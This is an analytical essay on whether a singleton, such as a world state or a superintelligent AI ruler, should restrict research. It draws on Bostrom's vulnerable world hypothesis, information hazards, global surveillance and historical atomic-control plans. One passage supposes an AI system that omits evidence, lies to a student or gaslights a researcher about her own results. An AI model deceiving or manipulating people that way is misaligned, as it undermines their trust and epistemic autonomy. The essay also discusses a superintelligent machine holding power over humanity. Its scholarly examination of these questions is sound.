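# Whether a singleton should restrict what people may learn and investigate

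## What a singleton is and what it could restrict

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Examples would be a world state or a very powerful artificial intelligence that governed everyone. A singleton could set one limit for all of humanity on what people may learn, teach and investigate. Some writers think it would have to, because they expect scientists to eventually discover something that lets a few people devastate civilization (Bostrom calls a version of this claim the vulnerable world hypothesis). Others think a society that forbids people to investigate some questions loses its means of discovering its mistakes, and that a world society would have no outsiders to point them out.

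### Bostrom's definition

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) names two powers that the top agency would have. It can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It can also exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. Control over knowledge is not on the list, so an agency that collects taxes, settles borders and lets people print what they like still meets the definition. The power to prevent threats does affect knowledge indirectly, though, because if a discovery could arm a rival, the agency must be able to deal with either the discovery or the rival.

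Bostrom's examples of singletons include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a friendly superintelligent machine strong enough that no other entity could thwart its plans. Some of his examples have no ruler. A moral code might tell its followers to treat one another better than they treat outsiders. Once enough people follow the code and can check on each other, outsiders do better by joining, and the code may spread to everybody. Bostrom counts the code as a singleton if it then directs behavior closely enough to coordinate the whole world. The idea is broader than world government, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* describes as all humankind under one common political authority. A government of the whole Earth might not qualify as a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach.

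A singleton that is a dictatorship might restrict knowledge through a censor's office. If the singleton is a universal moral code, the restriction would work more like a taboo. Nobody would forbid the research, but people would refuse to fund it, publish it or share a laboratory with the person who did it.

A singleton also doesn't have to run people's lives. Bostrom stresses that it could contain many different independent agents pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. A superintelligent machine acting as a singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life and only enforce a few background conditions, such as basic security. He warns against assuming that a singleton would have the habits of a large human bureaucracy, such as micromanaging. So a singleton that restricts one narrow kind of experiment and leaves everything else alone is a coherent possibility, and anyone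 arguing about restriction has to specify how much they mean.

According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve global coordination problems. His examples include arms races, a wasteful race to colonize space, and the seizure of a decisive technology by one state or group. Dangerous research can pose the same kind of problem. A country that gives it up alone loses the benefits and gains little safety, because the work continues elsewhere. A singleton could stop it everywhere at once. Bostrom thinks life originating on Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually, and that one with good enough surveillance and security technology might be stable forever. A singleton's mistake about what people may know could therefore last as long as the singleton itself.

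### Why a worldwide restriction differs from a national one

When one state bans a line of research today, the work can continue in other states. Bostrom lists the processes that limit the damage when one state goes wrong: competitors overtake it, other states invade or intervene, some of its people emigrate, technology and science filter in from abroad, and more successful societies serve as a model for reformers. None of these would operate in a bad singleton. A scientist whose research was banned could not continue it abroad, and the authorities could not learn from foreign journals what they had missed.

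The legal scholar Ilya Somin makes the same points against a world state in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*. He argues that the example of the West helped to bring down communism in Eastern Europe, and that a world government would by definition have little chance to learn from the achievements of other states. He concedes that a world government might remove national barriers and make it easier to move between regions. Easier movement would help a frustrated researcher only if the regions had different rules about research.

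A singleton also changes the ruler's incentives. Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2005) about the prospect of stable totalitarianism, observed that totalitarian states with freer neighbors must expose their future leaders to outside influences or fall dangerously behind. A singleton has no rivals, so ignorance largely loses this danger. Ignorance still leaves cures undiscovered, but no rival's success makes that loss visible.

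This reasoning rests on plausible mechanisms and very little data, because there has never been a singleton to observe. *Singleton*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes isolated societies such as Tokugawa Japan as the nearest evidence, but says that none of them fits well and that history offers no good case of a large, isolated, recent democracy. As a remedy, Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain an internal "ecology" of different societies. One region could then investigate what another forbade, but only as long as the singleton allowed it. Somin doubts that even constitutional guarantees of regional independence would hold for long, because central governments tend to gather power in a crisis, and the discovery of something dangerous would be such a crisis.

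### What a person stands to lose

Epistemic autonomy is a person's ability to form beliefs by their own reasoning. This includes being able to access evidence, choose which questions to pursue, and judge for themselves what the evidence supports, without others manipulating their judgment.

Some philosophers have described an ideal that goes much further, a thinker who takes nobody's word for anything. Matheson and Lougheed quote Elizabeth Fricker's sketch of this thinker in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a volume on the subject. Fricker thought that a human who tried to live like this would be paranoid or seriously deficient in some other way. Everyone depends on other people for most of what they know, so a singleton does not harm its citizens merely because they learn biology from biologists.

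T. M. Scanlon's condition, which Matheson and Lougheed also quote, is more useful. An autonomous person may rely on the judgment of others, but must have independent reasons to think it is likely to be correct and must weigh it against contrary evidence. Someone who lives under a national censor can sometimes meet this condition by consulting foreign sources. Under a singleton that controls what people learn, both the official account and the evidence for trusting it come from the singleton.

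It is disputed whether the choice of questions belongs on the list at all. On a narrow view of rational belief, a person does everything right if they respond properly to the evidence they have. Kawall (2024), in *Epistemic Autonomy and the Shaping of Our Epistemic Lives*, replies that on that view a government could confine its citizens to memorizing phone books without any epistemic loss to them. His example is deliberately silly, but the point applies to a singleton. A population that had never heard of genetics might reason perfectly about everything it had heard of and still be missing something.

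### One discovery and five restrictions

Suppose a biologist wants to know why some frogs survive a fungal disease that kills others. She alters the fungus and finds, to her surprise, that it now infects animals it never infected before. Her finding might help someone design a treatment, but it might also help someone do harm.

The singleton could let a researcher finish her work but stop her from publishing it. She would keep most of her autonomy, since she chose the question, holds the data and draws the conclusion. But her colleagues would lose access to the evidence, so they couldn't tell her if, for example, a contaminated sample explained the whole result. How much the authorities would have to withhold depends on what makes the result dangerous. *Types of information hazards*, a summary of Bostrom's categories on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes specific data, such as the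 genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from general ideas that create a risk even without details. Bostrom (2011) adds in *Information Hazards* that showing something is possible can make others more likely to repeat it. Publishing her conclusion without her methods might therefore not protect anyone.

A rule about research topics, such as one that forbids anyone to alter a fungus that infects animals, applies earlier. It removes a choice of question and all the evidence that the forbidden work would have produced. Such a ban easily stops the follow-up experiments. But she was studying resistance in frogs, and neither she nor anyone else knew where it would lead, so to stop the original surprise, the singleton would have to forbid a wide range of harmless research around it. The singleton might not even need a prohibition. Kawall imagines a community that never forbids girls to study past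 the age of ten but simply stops providing the schooling, and he still counts their autonomy as restricted. Similarly, if one authority pays for every laboratory in the world, refusing a grant stops the research as a ban would.

A singleton could also leave the laboratories alone and restrict the curriculum. Suppose a biologist publishes evidence that a fungus that kills frogs can change hosts. A few hundred specialists read her paper, but pupils learn only that the fungus kills frogs. They technically have access to the evidence, because the paper is in the library, but few people pursue a question they have never encountered. Jackson's *What's Epistemic about Epistemic Paternalism?* points out that a teacher can also steer pupils' judgment without hiding any evidence, by choosing the order in which it appears, or by praising simplicity in a theory and not mentioning explanatory power. Every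 textbook leaves out most findings, so what matters is whether its writers omitted her result for lack of space or to keep pupils from thinking about it.

A more thorough singleton would hide the fact that the field exists. It would give the biologist a comfortable post among the few people who already know, and remove the journals, department names and library headings. A student elsewhere could not apply to study the subject. She also could not ask why or vote for somebody who would lift the restriction, as she could under an open ban. She would lose both access and choice, and if officials had to lie to cover the gap, she would also lose her freedom from manipulation. The reason for such secrecy is that an announced ban draws attention to the field. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard: drawing attention to a potent idea can raise the risk, even when the idea is already in print.

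An AI's answers can also restrict what people learn. Suppose a student asks an AI system whether the fungus can move to other animals. If the system openly refuses to answer, she loses the evidence but learns that there is something to know, and her judgment is intact. If it answers truthfully but leaves out the one relevant experiment, she may never suspect that anything is missing. If it tells her that the fungus cannot move to other animals, it has deceived her. Jackson places interferences on a similar scale, from the unwanted fact at the mild end, through selective presentation, to lying and brainwashing. The biologist could fare worse than the student. An AI that persuaded her that she had misread her own correct results would come close to gaslighting, which Kawall describes as an attack on the victim's trust in her own ability to tell what is true. The danger grows as people rely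 more on AI. Philosophers on the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Epistemic Autonomy* project describe the use of tools like ChatGPT as "outsourcing" some of our thinking, and if the singleton is itself a machine, people might be outsourcing their thinking to their ruler.

### Whose good the restriction serves

The singleton could give the biologist the same order for different reasons. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets three conditions for a paternalistic act: it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, the person has not consented, and the interferer acts only because he believes it will promote that person's good. Forbidding the biologist to handle the fungus because she might fall ill would be paternalistic, but forbidding her to publish because a stranger might use the paper to start an epidemic would not, since that ban protects other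 people. John Stuart Mill put great weight on this difference. In a passage reprinted in Pomona College's *Paternalism* (2012), he allowed power over an adult against his will only "to prevent harm to others".

A ban on publishing restricts one person for the sake of many, which makes it harder to tell whether the ban is paternalistic. Dworkin compares a ban on making cigarettes with a ban on polluting the air. Both restrict the manufacturer, but informed smokers accept the risk, while people who breathe factory smoke do not. He therefore counts only the cigarette ban as paternalism, and calls it "impure" because it restricts people beyond those it protects. Suppressing the biologist's paper would be like the cigarette ban if the aim were to spare its readers distress, and like the pollution ban if the aim were to protect people whom some reader might infect.

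Epistemic paternalism is narrower. It means controlling what people learn, without their consent, so that they end up with better beliefs. The usual example is a judge who keeps prejudicial evidence from a jury because the jurors would probably give it too much weight. Jackson shows that withholding evidence is only one method, and defines epistemic paternalism as, roughly, an intentional and significant interference with someone's inquiry, without their consent, for their own epistemic good. She insists on consent because consultation is too weak a test. A singleton that asked its citizens whether to drop a subject from schools, and dropped it after they voted no, would have consulted them without getting their consent. If they had voted yes, at least those in the majority would have consented.

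Purely epistemic motives are rare. Jackson notes that the judge cares about true beliefs largely because he wants the guilty convicted and the innocent freed, and a singleton's motives would be at least as mixed. It might drop the biologist's result from textbooks because most pupils would misunderstand it, and also because a few would understand it well enough to do harm. Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij defends some epistemic paternalism, but only when the epistemic and the other reasons support the same restriction. A singleton might also restrict the curriculum to protect its own power, which would help neither the pupils nor anyone they might harm. The ability to protect its supremacy is part of what makes an agency a singleton, and a ruler who used the curriculum for this would have every reason to give a different justification.

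### Whether it can and whether it may

Whether a singleton could keep knowledge from people is a separate question from whether it should. Dropping the fungus from school textbooks might be easy but wrong. Withholding the recipe for a weapon might be right, as Kawall allows when he mentions instructions for improvised explosives, but hopeless once enough people have the recipe. Objections to censorship can likewise be about whether it would work or whether it is right. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress discussion often backfire, because an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the idea is valuable. That objection should worry even someone who thinks the suppression is just. Better methods of concealment would weaken it, whereas an objection based on autonomy would grow stronger if the censorship worked.

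Some of the technologies that could help a singleton form could also help it enforce restrictions on research. Stopping a journal from printing a paper takes a few officials, but stopping a determined person from running an experiment at home takes a person or machine to watch the home. Bostrom lists improved surveillance, reliable lie detection and mind control among the technologies that might help a singleton form, and wider use of cryptography among those that might hinder a strongly centralized one. Anyone who defends a restriction that works only under constant surveillance must also defend the surveillance.

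## The argument from discoveries that could destroy civilization

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn have been white, meaning beneficial, and many have been some shade of gray. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, which would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He attributes this to luck, because he sees little sign that people have been careful or wise about technology. People can take balls out of the urn but cannot put them back, so if it contains a black ball and people keep drawing, somebody will eventually draw it.

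### The hypothesis

The vulnerable world hypothesis makes this more precise. It holds that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Three features of the present world make up this condition:

- States cannot watch people closely enough to reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something illegal, even something that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
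- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. Fifteen percent is now about 1.2 billion people. As a share of humanity, that is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu. He wants the threshold to mark how bad an event must be to outweigh reasonable objections to mass surveillance and world government, and he sets it below extinction because he thinks a lesser catastrophe would be bad enough.

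Even if the hypothesis is true, civilization could survive if the world leaves the default condition in time. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

His definition of "technology" includes scientific ideas, institutional designs and ideologies as well as machines. Nearly all his examples are weapons or physical processes, but a singleton that adopted the whole definition could use it to justify policing political ideas along with laboratories.

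### Easy nukes

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough.

Szilard would want to keep the discovery secret, but to do that he would have to persuade other physicists to stop publishing. Few would listen unless he told them why, and telling them would spread the secret. Suppose he convinced the American government, and it banned nuclear physics outside secure facilities. The government couldn't explain the ban without revealing the secret. Physicists who lost their jobs would try to guess the reason, and some would guess correctly. One might show off by telling a friend, and another might publish his guess because he thought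 the ban was wrong.

Bostrom notes that when many people can each release a secret on their own, the chance that somebody does approaches certainty as their number grows. If each of 300 physicists independently had a 1 percent chance of revealing the secret, the chance that they all kept quiet would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent.

In his story, foreign scientists also make the discovery independently, and spies carry it abroad. A singleton could contain the discovery better than President Roosevelt could have, because it could close physics departments everywhere and would have no foreign governments to contend with. But the physicists who lost their jobs could still make the discovery, as could any bright student with a battery.

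The authorities could instead try to remove the materials by banning glass production and confiscating windows, but broken glass would lie around for years. Bostrom imagines police raids, paid informers and execution on the spot for possessing forbidden materials, and he calls this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic version, society collapses until nobody can assemble a bomb, but the survivors remember how the bomb works, or their descendants rediscover it once they take up physics again.

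### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom calls this situation a Type-1 vulnerability, meaning that a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the default condition, the apocalyptic residual will very probably devastate civilization with it. The more destructive the technology is, the less easy it has to be to use. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if they could spend that year making a germ that killed billions after a single release, civilization would probably not last more than a few years. He points out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda sought nuclear and biological weapons.

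Destruction can also become more tempting without becoming easier. In "safe first strike" (Type-2a), new technology gives powerful states a reason to attack. If submarines had been easy to track during the Cold War, for example, neither superpower could have counted on being able to retaliate, and each would have had a motive to strike first. In "worse global warming" (Type-2b), huge numbers of people each do slight damage for ordinary reasons such as money or convenience, and the combined damage is catastrophic. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive that the emissions expected to cause about 3°C of warming would instead cause 15 or 20°C.

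The remaining kind, "surprising strangelets" (Type-0), requires no bad motives. In this scenario, physicists run an experiment they have good reason to think is safe, and it converts the planet into an exotic form of matter. Bostrom considers this accident extremely unlikely, but he gives a real example of a miscalculation. Before the American Castle Bravo test in 1954, scientists predicted an explosion of about 6 megatons. It reached 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute.

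Of these four, the easy nukes scenario gives by far the strongest reason to keep a recipe from the public. The states in a nuclear standoff already have the knowledge, and the world's drivers need an emissions rule that someone can enforce. There is good reason to delay the physicists' experiment, but they need more research and more people to check their calculations before they run it.

### How few people it would take

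Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an apocalyptic residual that no penalty would deter. In a population of 8 billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. Most of them might lack the means, so the risk depends on how many people are both willing and able. Suppose a technique required training that only a million people had. If trained people were as likely as anyone else to want destruction, the expected number of attackers would be one, and the chance of at least one would be about 63 percent.

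Bostrom offers no data for his assumption of one in a million. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that not many people want to cause a global catastrophe. That is consistent with Bostrom's figure, which implies only 8,000 such people out of 8 billion. The objection would defeat the argument only if the true number were far smaller or nearly all of these people were incompetent. At one in a billion, there would be eight such people, which would be enough to destroy civilization if each could release a germ that killed billions, but not if each could destroy only one city.

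A singleton that tried to solve the problem by making people kinder might reduce the risk only slightly. Bostrom says that halving the apocalyptic residual would plausibly cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 percent. He states the assumption behind this figure but not the arithmetic, which can be reconstructed as follows.

Let N be the number of people who are willing and able to attack, and M the number of attackers it would take to devastate civilization. Devastation happens if N is at least as large as M. Nobody knows M in advance, because nobody knows how destructive the technology will be. Bostrom suggests treating each order of magnitude as about equally likely, so M is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000. If the possible values start at 1 and cover k orders of magnitude, then the probability of devastation is

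log₁₀(N) / k

for any N within that range. Halving N subtracts log₁₀(2), or about 0.30, from the numerator. The probability therefore falls by 0.30/k, which is 10 percentage points when k is 3 and 5 points when k is 6.

Bostrom imagines a technology with which an average person could kill anywhere from a million people to everyone alive. Killing 1.2 billion people would take 1,200 attackers at the weak end of that range and one at the strong end, a difference of about three orders of magnitude.

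These are percentage points of probability, and they equal the percentage of the risk removed only when devastation was nearly certain to begin with. If N is 30 and k is 3, halving N lowers the probability from about 49 to 39 percent, which removes a fifth of the risk. If there are 8,000 capable attackers and 1,200 are always enough to cause devastation, halving their number to 4,000 doesn't change the probability. It would take thirteen halvings to bring 8,000 below one.

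The same formula applies to a restriction on knowledge that only partly works. Suppose a ban kept a recipe from 90 percent of the people who would otherwise have misused it. N would fall to a tenth of its value, and the probability of devastation would fall by 33 points if k is 3, or 17 points if k is 6. That reduction is worthwhile, but much smaller than 90 percent. A ban that kept the recipe from 90 percent of the public would probably do worse, because people who want to use a weapon will look for it harder than people who don't.

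### What Bostrom would restrict

Bostrom rejects the idea that a singleton should stop all research. He defines technology so broadly that a halt would require inventive activity to more or less cease worldwide. He thinks this is hardly realistic, and that if it happened, the permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe, meaning a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

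He does think it can make sense to give up particular lines of work. His main example is laser isotope separation, a way to enrich uranium. If enrichment takes less energy or a smaller plant, material for a bomb is easier to produce, and he doubts that slightly cheaper nuclear power would make up for this. He would also discourage work on biological weapons and on any form of geoengineering that would let random individuals alter the climate. He is skeptical of amateur genetic engineering, and asks whether glow-in-the-dark house plants are worth the risk of giving more people such tools.

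These examples follow from a principle Bostrom calls differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. It can help even if every possible invention will be made eventually, because the order matters. The world is safer if laboratories learn to quickly detect new diseases before amateurs learn to make them. Bostrom rejects the excuse that somebody else will do the work anyway. He says a scientist's efforts would be a waste of time if they didn't bring the discovery forward at all. Even a month's delay could matter if the danger recurs every month until there is a defense.

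The principle requires a way to tell which inventions are dangerous before anyone makes them. In Bostrom's original urn, nobody can tell a ball's color before drawing it, so he adds textures that hint at the color. Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* proposes a map of possible technologies that would show in advance where the dangerous ones lie. Such a map would help a cautious funder, but it would also be very useful to an attacker, so a singleton that relied on one would have a strong reason to keep it secret. Bostrom admits that good timing does not protect a world in which destruction is permanently easier than defense, and even a perfect map would not solve that problem.

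He thinks less of censorship, which he calls "at best a stopgap measure", mainly because other people can rediscover what the censor has hidden. He adds that scientists' attempts to censor themselves have mostly been half-hearted and ineffective, though a successful attempt might leave no public record. A stopgap can still be valuable if a vaccine is a year away. A singleton could also fix one weakness he mentions by preventing authors from sending a paper that one journal has refused to a less careful one. It would have more trouble preventing them from posting the paper on a personal website.

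### When information is hazardous

*Information Hazards* classifies more broadly the ways true information can do harm. Besides data, ideas and attention, it lists three other ways harmful information can travel. People may copy a bad example, a statement may reveal something about the person who makes it, and a vivid description may stir up feelings that a dry one would not. The paper also sorts hazards by the harm they do. Information may strengthen an adversary, damage social norms or markets, mislead people who reason badly or hold false beliefs, spoil a valuable state of mind such as innocence, or disrupt a computer system. The last group, development hazards, is closest to the vulnerable world hypothesis. These hazards arise when progress in a field gives people harmful capabilities, whether or not they have a particular enemy.

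A singleton would reduce some of these hazards because it would have no foreign states to keep secrets from, but it might come to see its own citizens as the adversary.

Restricting knowledge can also endanger the people who have it. When Stalin's wife died in 1932, apparently by suicide, the authorities announced that she had died of appendicitis. Two doctors refused to sign the false death certificate. A court later sentenced them to death in a supposedly unrelated case.

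Bostrom thinks the best response to hazardous information is often to do nothing, because the benefits of knowledge far outweigh the costs. A government can also spend less on a dangerous subject without forbidding it. If the danger comes from people knowing only part of the truth, the remedy may be to tell them the rest. He also warns that restrictions have often served special interests. He quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that people with access to secrets owe much of their power to that access, so it's unsurprising that they think publication is dangerous. A singleton would have to rely on such people to say what should stay secret.

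The essay ends by describing two possible policies without choosing between them. A society could give up its unconditional commitment to the pursuit of truth and decide which fields to promote, leave alone or impede. Bostrom would then want outsiders to help decide, since scholars tend to believe that their own field deserves support. Alternatively, the society could keep a nearly unlimited freedom of inquiry and accept the resulting harm. He suggests that the strongest reason for this second policy may itself be an information hazard, because norms of honesty and truth-seeking are fragile and people who see convenient exceptions may stop respecting them. This risk is a stronger argument against a censor with wide discretion than against a short, published list of forbidden experiments, though such a list can grow.

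### Watching everyone

Since censorship will fail, Bostrom looks for a general remedy in stopping harmful acts. People could learn how to make the weapon, but the authorities would catch anyone who started to build it. He calls this preventive policing, and it would have to be almost perfect to protect against a Type-1 vulnerability.

Bostrom's illustration is the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI interprets the wearer's hand movements and the objects nearby. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "freedom officer", who can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own. Software blurs intimate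 body parts, and both machines and people watch the officers for abuse. He says he chose the Orwellian name to remind readers of everything such a system could do.

He estimates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 percent of global economic output. For 8 billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks the system would plausibly save money overall because it could nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes.

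A country could not protect itself just by monitoring its own citizens. If a single release of a germ could kill billions, a state that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everybody, even if it refused because its constitution guaranteed privacy. Bostrom compares such a state to a failed state that shelters pirates. He therefore adds global governance strong enough to make every state comply. He argues that surveillance and global governance together would stabilize most vulnerabilities and make continued scientific development safe. A world with both would look much like a singleton, though Bostrom notes that one dominant superpower could be enough if it were able to impose the measures in an emergency.

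### Building it before anyone needs it

Bostrom thinks the obvious compromise, waiting until somebody discovers a black ball, would probably leave too little time to respond. He imagines that a leading laboratory published a paper last week, and that a blogger is now explaining how anyone could use it for mass destruction. The authorities might have days or hours to act, while a worldwide monitoring system would take many years to build. He also doesn't expect international agreement to come quickly, since the superpowers lived for decades with the fear of nuclear war and achieved only limited disarmament.

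Bostrom suggests that states could, in theory, build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. He quotes an objection that Julian Sanchez wrote for the Cato Institute in 2013, in reply to two defenders of the American government's bulk collection of phone records. Sanchez imagines compulsory cameras in every home that the police may activate only with a warrant. Even if the police obeyed this rule scrupulously for years, the cameras would still be there, and hard to remove, when someone malicious, panicked, or too sure of his own judgment came to power. Bostrom calls this danger "turnkey totalitarianism", which was also the headline of a 2013 Salon article praising Sanchez's post.

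Bostrom accepts that the danger is real. He proposes "structured transparency", which means designing the system so that no single person or office controls it. Several independent parties would have to agree before it operated, and each official would see only the information needed for a decision, with names and faces removed where possible. He also argues that starting such a project carefully in calm times might lower the risk of totalitarianism, compared with starting one recklessly in a panic. But he concedes that people could subvert the design, that flaws might only appear after years of use, and that other governments might copy the cameras without the safeguards.

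Structured transparency is harder to achieve under a singleton. The parties who must give permission are a safeguard only if the government cannot replace them, and a singleton by definition can prevent threats to its supremacy. A democratic world republic might divide its powers well enough for courts and regional governments to refuse permission, but a dictator could end the parties' independence at any time.

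Bostrom gives no overall verdict. He says that the hypothesis provides a reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, about as strong as the hypothesis is probable. He also lists serious drawbacks: despotic governments could protect themselves from rebellion, and a bad ideology could capture the world government. In a comment on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader complains that critics often misread Bostrom, and says he calls mass surveillance necessary only if someone discovers a biological weapon that could kill billions in a single use. That account is a little too narrow, because Bostrom says in his policy summary that a general ability to cope with inventions that give many people the means of mass destruction would require worldwide surveillance in real time. In some scenarios, he adds, the surveillance would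 have to be in place before the invention. But he never says that the world should, all things considered, build it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists how little intervention would keep the world stable as an open question, with AI-enabled surveillance as its example.

### Whether inquiry would stay free

Bostrom says that surveillance would make it safe to continue research, meaning that civilization would probably survive the results. Whether researchers would remain free is a separate question. In principle, they might lose very little freedom, since the system exists to stop acts of mass destruction and his argument supports suppressing only what a very large majority strongly opposes. People could still read, publish and argue as before.

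But an experiment is also an act. When the biologist who studies frogs alters her fungus, a camera around her neck records much the same equipment and hand movements as it would if she were making a weapon. Bostrom says that the feasibility of policing depends on whether dangerous actions can be distinguished from ones nobody wants to prohibit. In biology, that will often depend on what the researcher intends. If the algorithm can't distinguish the two, an officer must interrupt her or trust her, and the simplest solution for the authorities is to let only licensed people do such work, which would restrict research after all.

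False alarms would also fall mainly on researchers. If the system wrongly flagged one wearer in 100,000 each day, it would produce 80,000 false alarms a day worldwide. Chemists and biologists would have to explain themselves repeatedly, and some would choose subjects less likely to trigger alarms.

Somebody must also tell the algorithm what to look for. After the biologist finds that her fungus can infect new animals, the system cannot detect anyone misusing her method until officials know about the method. They would therefore need to hear of dangerous findings early, perhaps before publication. Their list of suspicious procedures would be a catalog of ways to cause mass death. The government could hardly publish it, so outsiders could not check whether it also included procedures that merely embarrassed the government.

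Reading would not be private either. Bostrom points out that the authorities would not need to break encryption, because the tags would let them see everything people typed and everything on their screens. He concedes that people who feel they are always on the record might become "guarded and blandly conventional". Some evidence suggests that much weaker surveillance has this effect. According to The Conversation's *Freedom of thought is under threat*, Americans' searches for terms that might get them into trouble fell by 10 percent after Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 how heavily their government was monitoring the internet. A scientist under the Panopticon would be free to ask whether a harmless fungus could become a deadly one, but she would know that an officer might question her reasons.

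Bostrom suggests that anyone acting on his argument might start with narrower measures. Governments could check the backgrounds of people who work in certain laboratories, and a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order so that fewer people owned the machines. These measures would leave most inquiry unrestricted, but they would protect only against weapons that require a laboratory or a specialist supplier. They would not prevent someone from building the bomb in his story, which required a battery, some metal and a piece of glass.

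## A ban on named research under an international authority

A singleton that did not want to watch everyone could forbid a few named lines of research and leave the rest open. One detailed plan of this kind, from 1946, concerns atomic energy, and another, from 2025, concerns artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task.

### Why inspectors would not have been enough

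Seven months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, proposed a way to prevent atomic war. The committee, under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, unanimously rejected its own starting point, the then-obvious idea that every government should promise not to build atomic bombs and admit inspectors to check. Most of the steps toward a bomb are also steps toward a power station, so inspectors would have to work out what the owner of a plant intended.

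The inspectors would also need to be numerous and intrusive. By one estimate, a single uranium enrichment plant would require 300. They would have to question people of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked, and probably students too. The committee thought Americans would find this as obnoxious as anyone else. It also doubted that good scientists would take a job that consisted mostly of auditing, and inspectors who did no research would soon fall behind and be unable to look intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

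The most serious problem was rivalry. A country that suspected its neighbor of cheating would have a strong reason to cheat as well, and more inspectors would not remove the suspicion.

### What the atomic authority would have kept

The committee therefore wanted to take the dangerous work away from nations. An international Atomic Development Authority would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium. It would run the mines and refineries, and build and operate the plants that produced material for bombs. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argued that this would make cheating much easier to recognize. If only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium, anyone else's mine would be a violation, whatever the owner meant to do with the ore.

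Although the plan was meant to prevent atomic war, the Authority would also do research on atomic explosives. Nobody yet knew what kinds of atomic weapon were possible, and the committee thought this ignorance was dangerous. If everyone stopped studying the subject, the Authority could not tell where safe work ended and dangerous work began. If nations studied it separately, they would be in an arms race. So the committee gave the subject to the Authority, which had to be the first to know if a new material could be used in a bomb.

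*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed leaving some atomic work outside the Authority's monopoly. It argued that the disadvantages of a total monopoly might make any international agreement impossible. Universities, companies and national laboratories would be free to study applications, with the Authority's encouragement. They could purify radioactive isotopes for industry and, with a license, build small research reactors using fuel that the Authority had "denatured" to make it unsuitable for bombs. The Authority's own researchers would visit these laboratories, partly as colleagues and partly as inspectors.

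This division between safe and dangerous work depended on the physical fact that uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction, so controlling uranium was enough to control atomic energy. The committee admitted that its task would be vastly harder if people might soon get atomic energy from clay or iron. That possibility is close to Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, in which the committee's plan would have been useless.

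The committee expected a constant stream of new knowledge but did not think it would make safeguards impossible. It was wrong about at least one discovery, because it thought people might never learn to reproduce the fusion of light nuclei that powers the sun, and the United States set off a hydrogen bomb in 1952. The plan would probably have survived this mistake, since a hydrogen bomb needs an ordinary atomic bomb to ignite it, and an atomic bomb needs uranium or plutonium.

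### Why the plan failed

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations in June 1946. The Soviet Union vetoed it, according to Wikipedia's *Acheson–Lilienthal Report*. The main dispute was over timing, since the United States wanted to keep its bombs until international controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before it accepted controls. Baruch had also insisted that no country could use its veto to escape punishment for a violation, and the Soviet Union expected to lose most votes.

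The committee's own standards for a good plan had made this harder. One was that a nation such as the United States should still be relatively secure if the plan collapsed. That might have reassured Congress, but it gave the Soviet Union little reason to let foreign geologists survey its territory.

A singleton would not have to persuade a rival, but the committee's worry about ignorance would still apply to it. If it banned a subject for everyone, including itself, it might not recognize the subject when somebody approached it from a new direction.

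### The draft treaty on superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would prevent anyone from building a superintelligence until people know how to do so safely, which could take decades. The plan would ban named research for everyone. It comes from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if people build it with anything like present methods.

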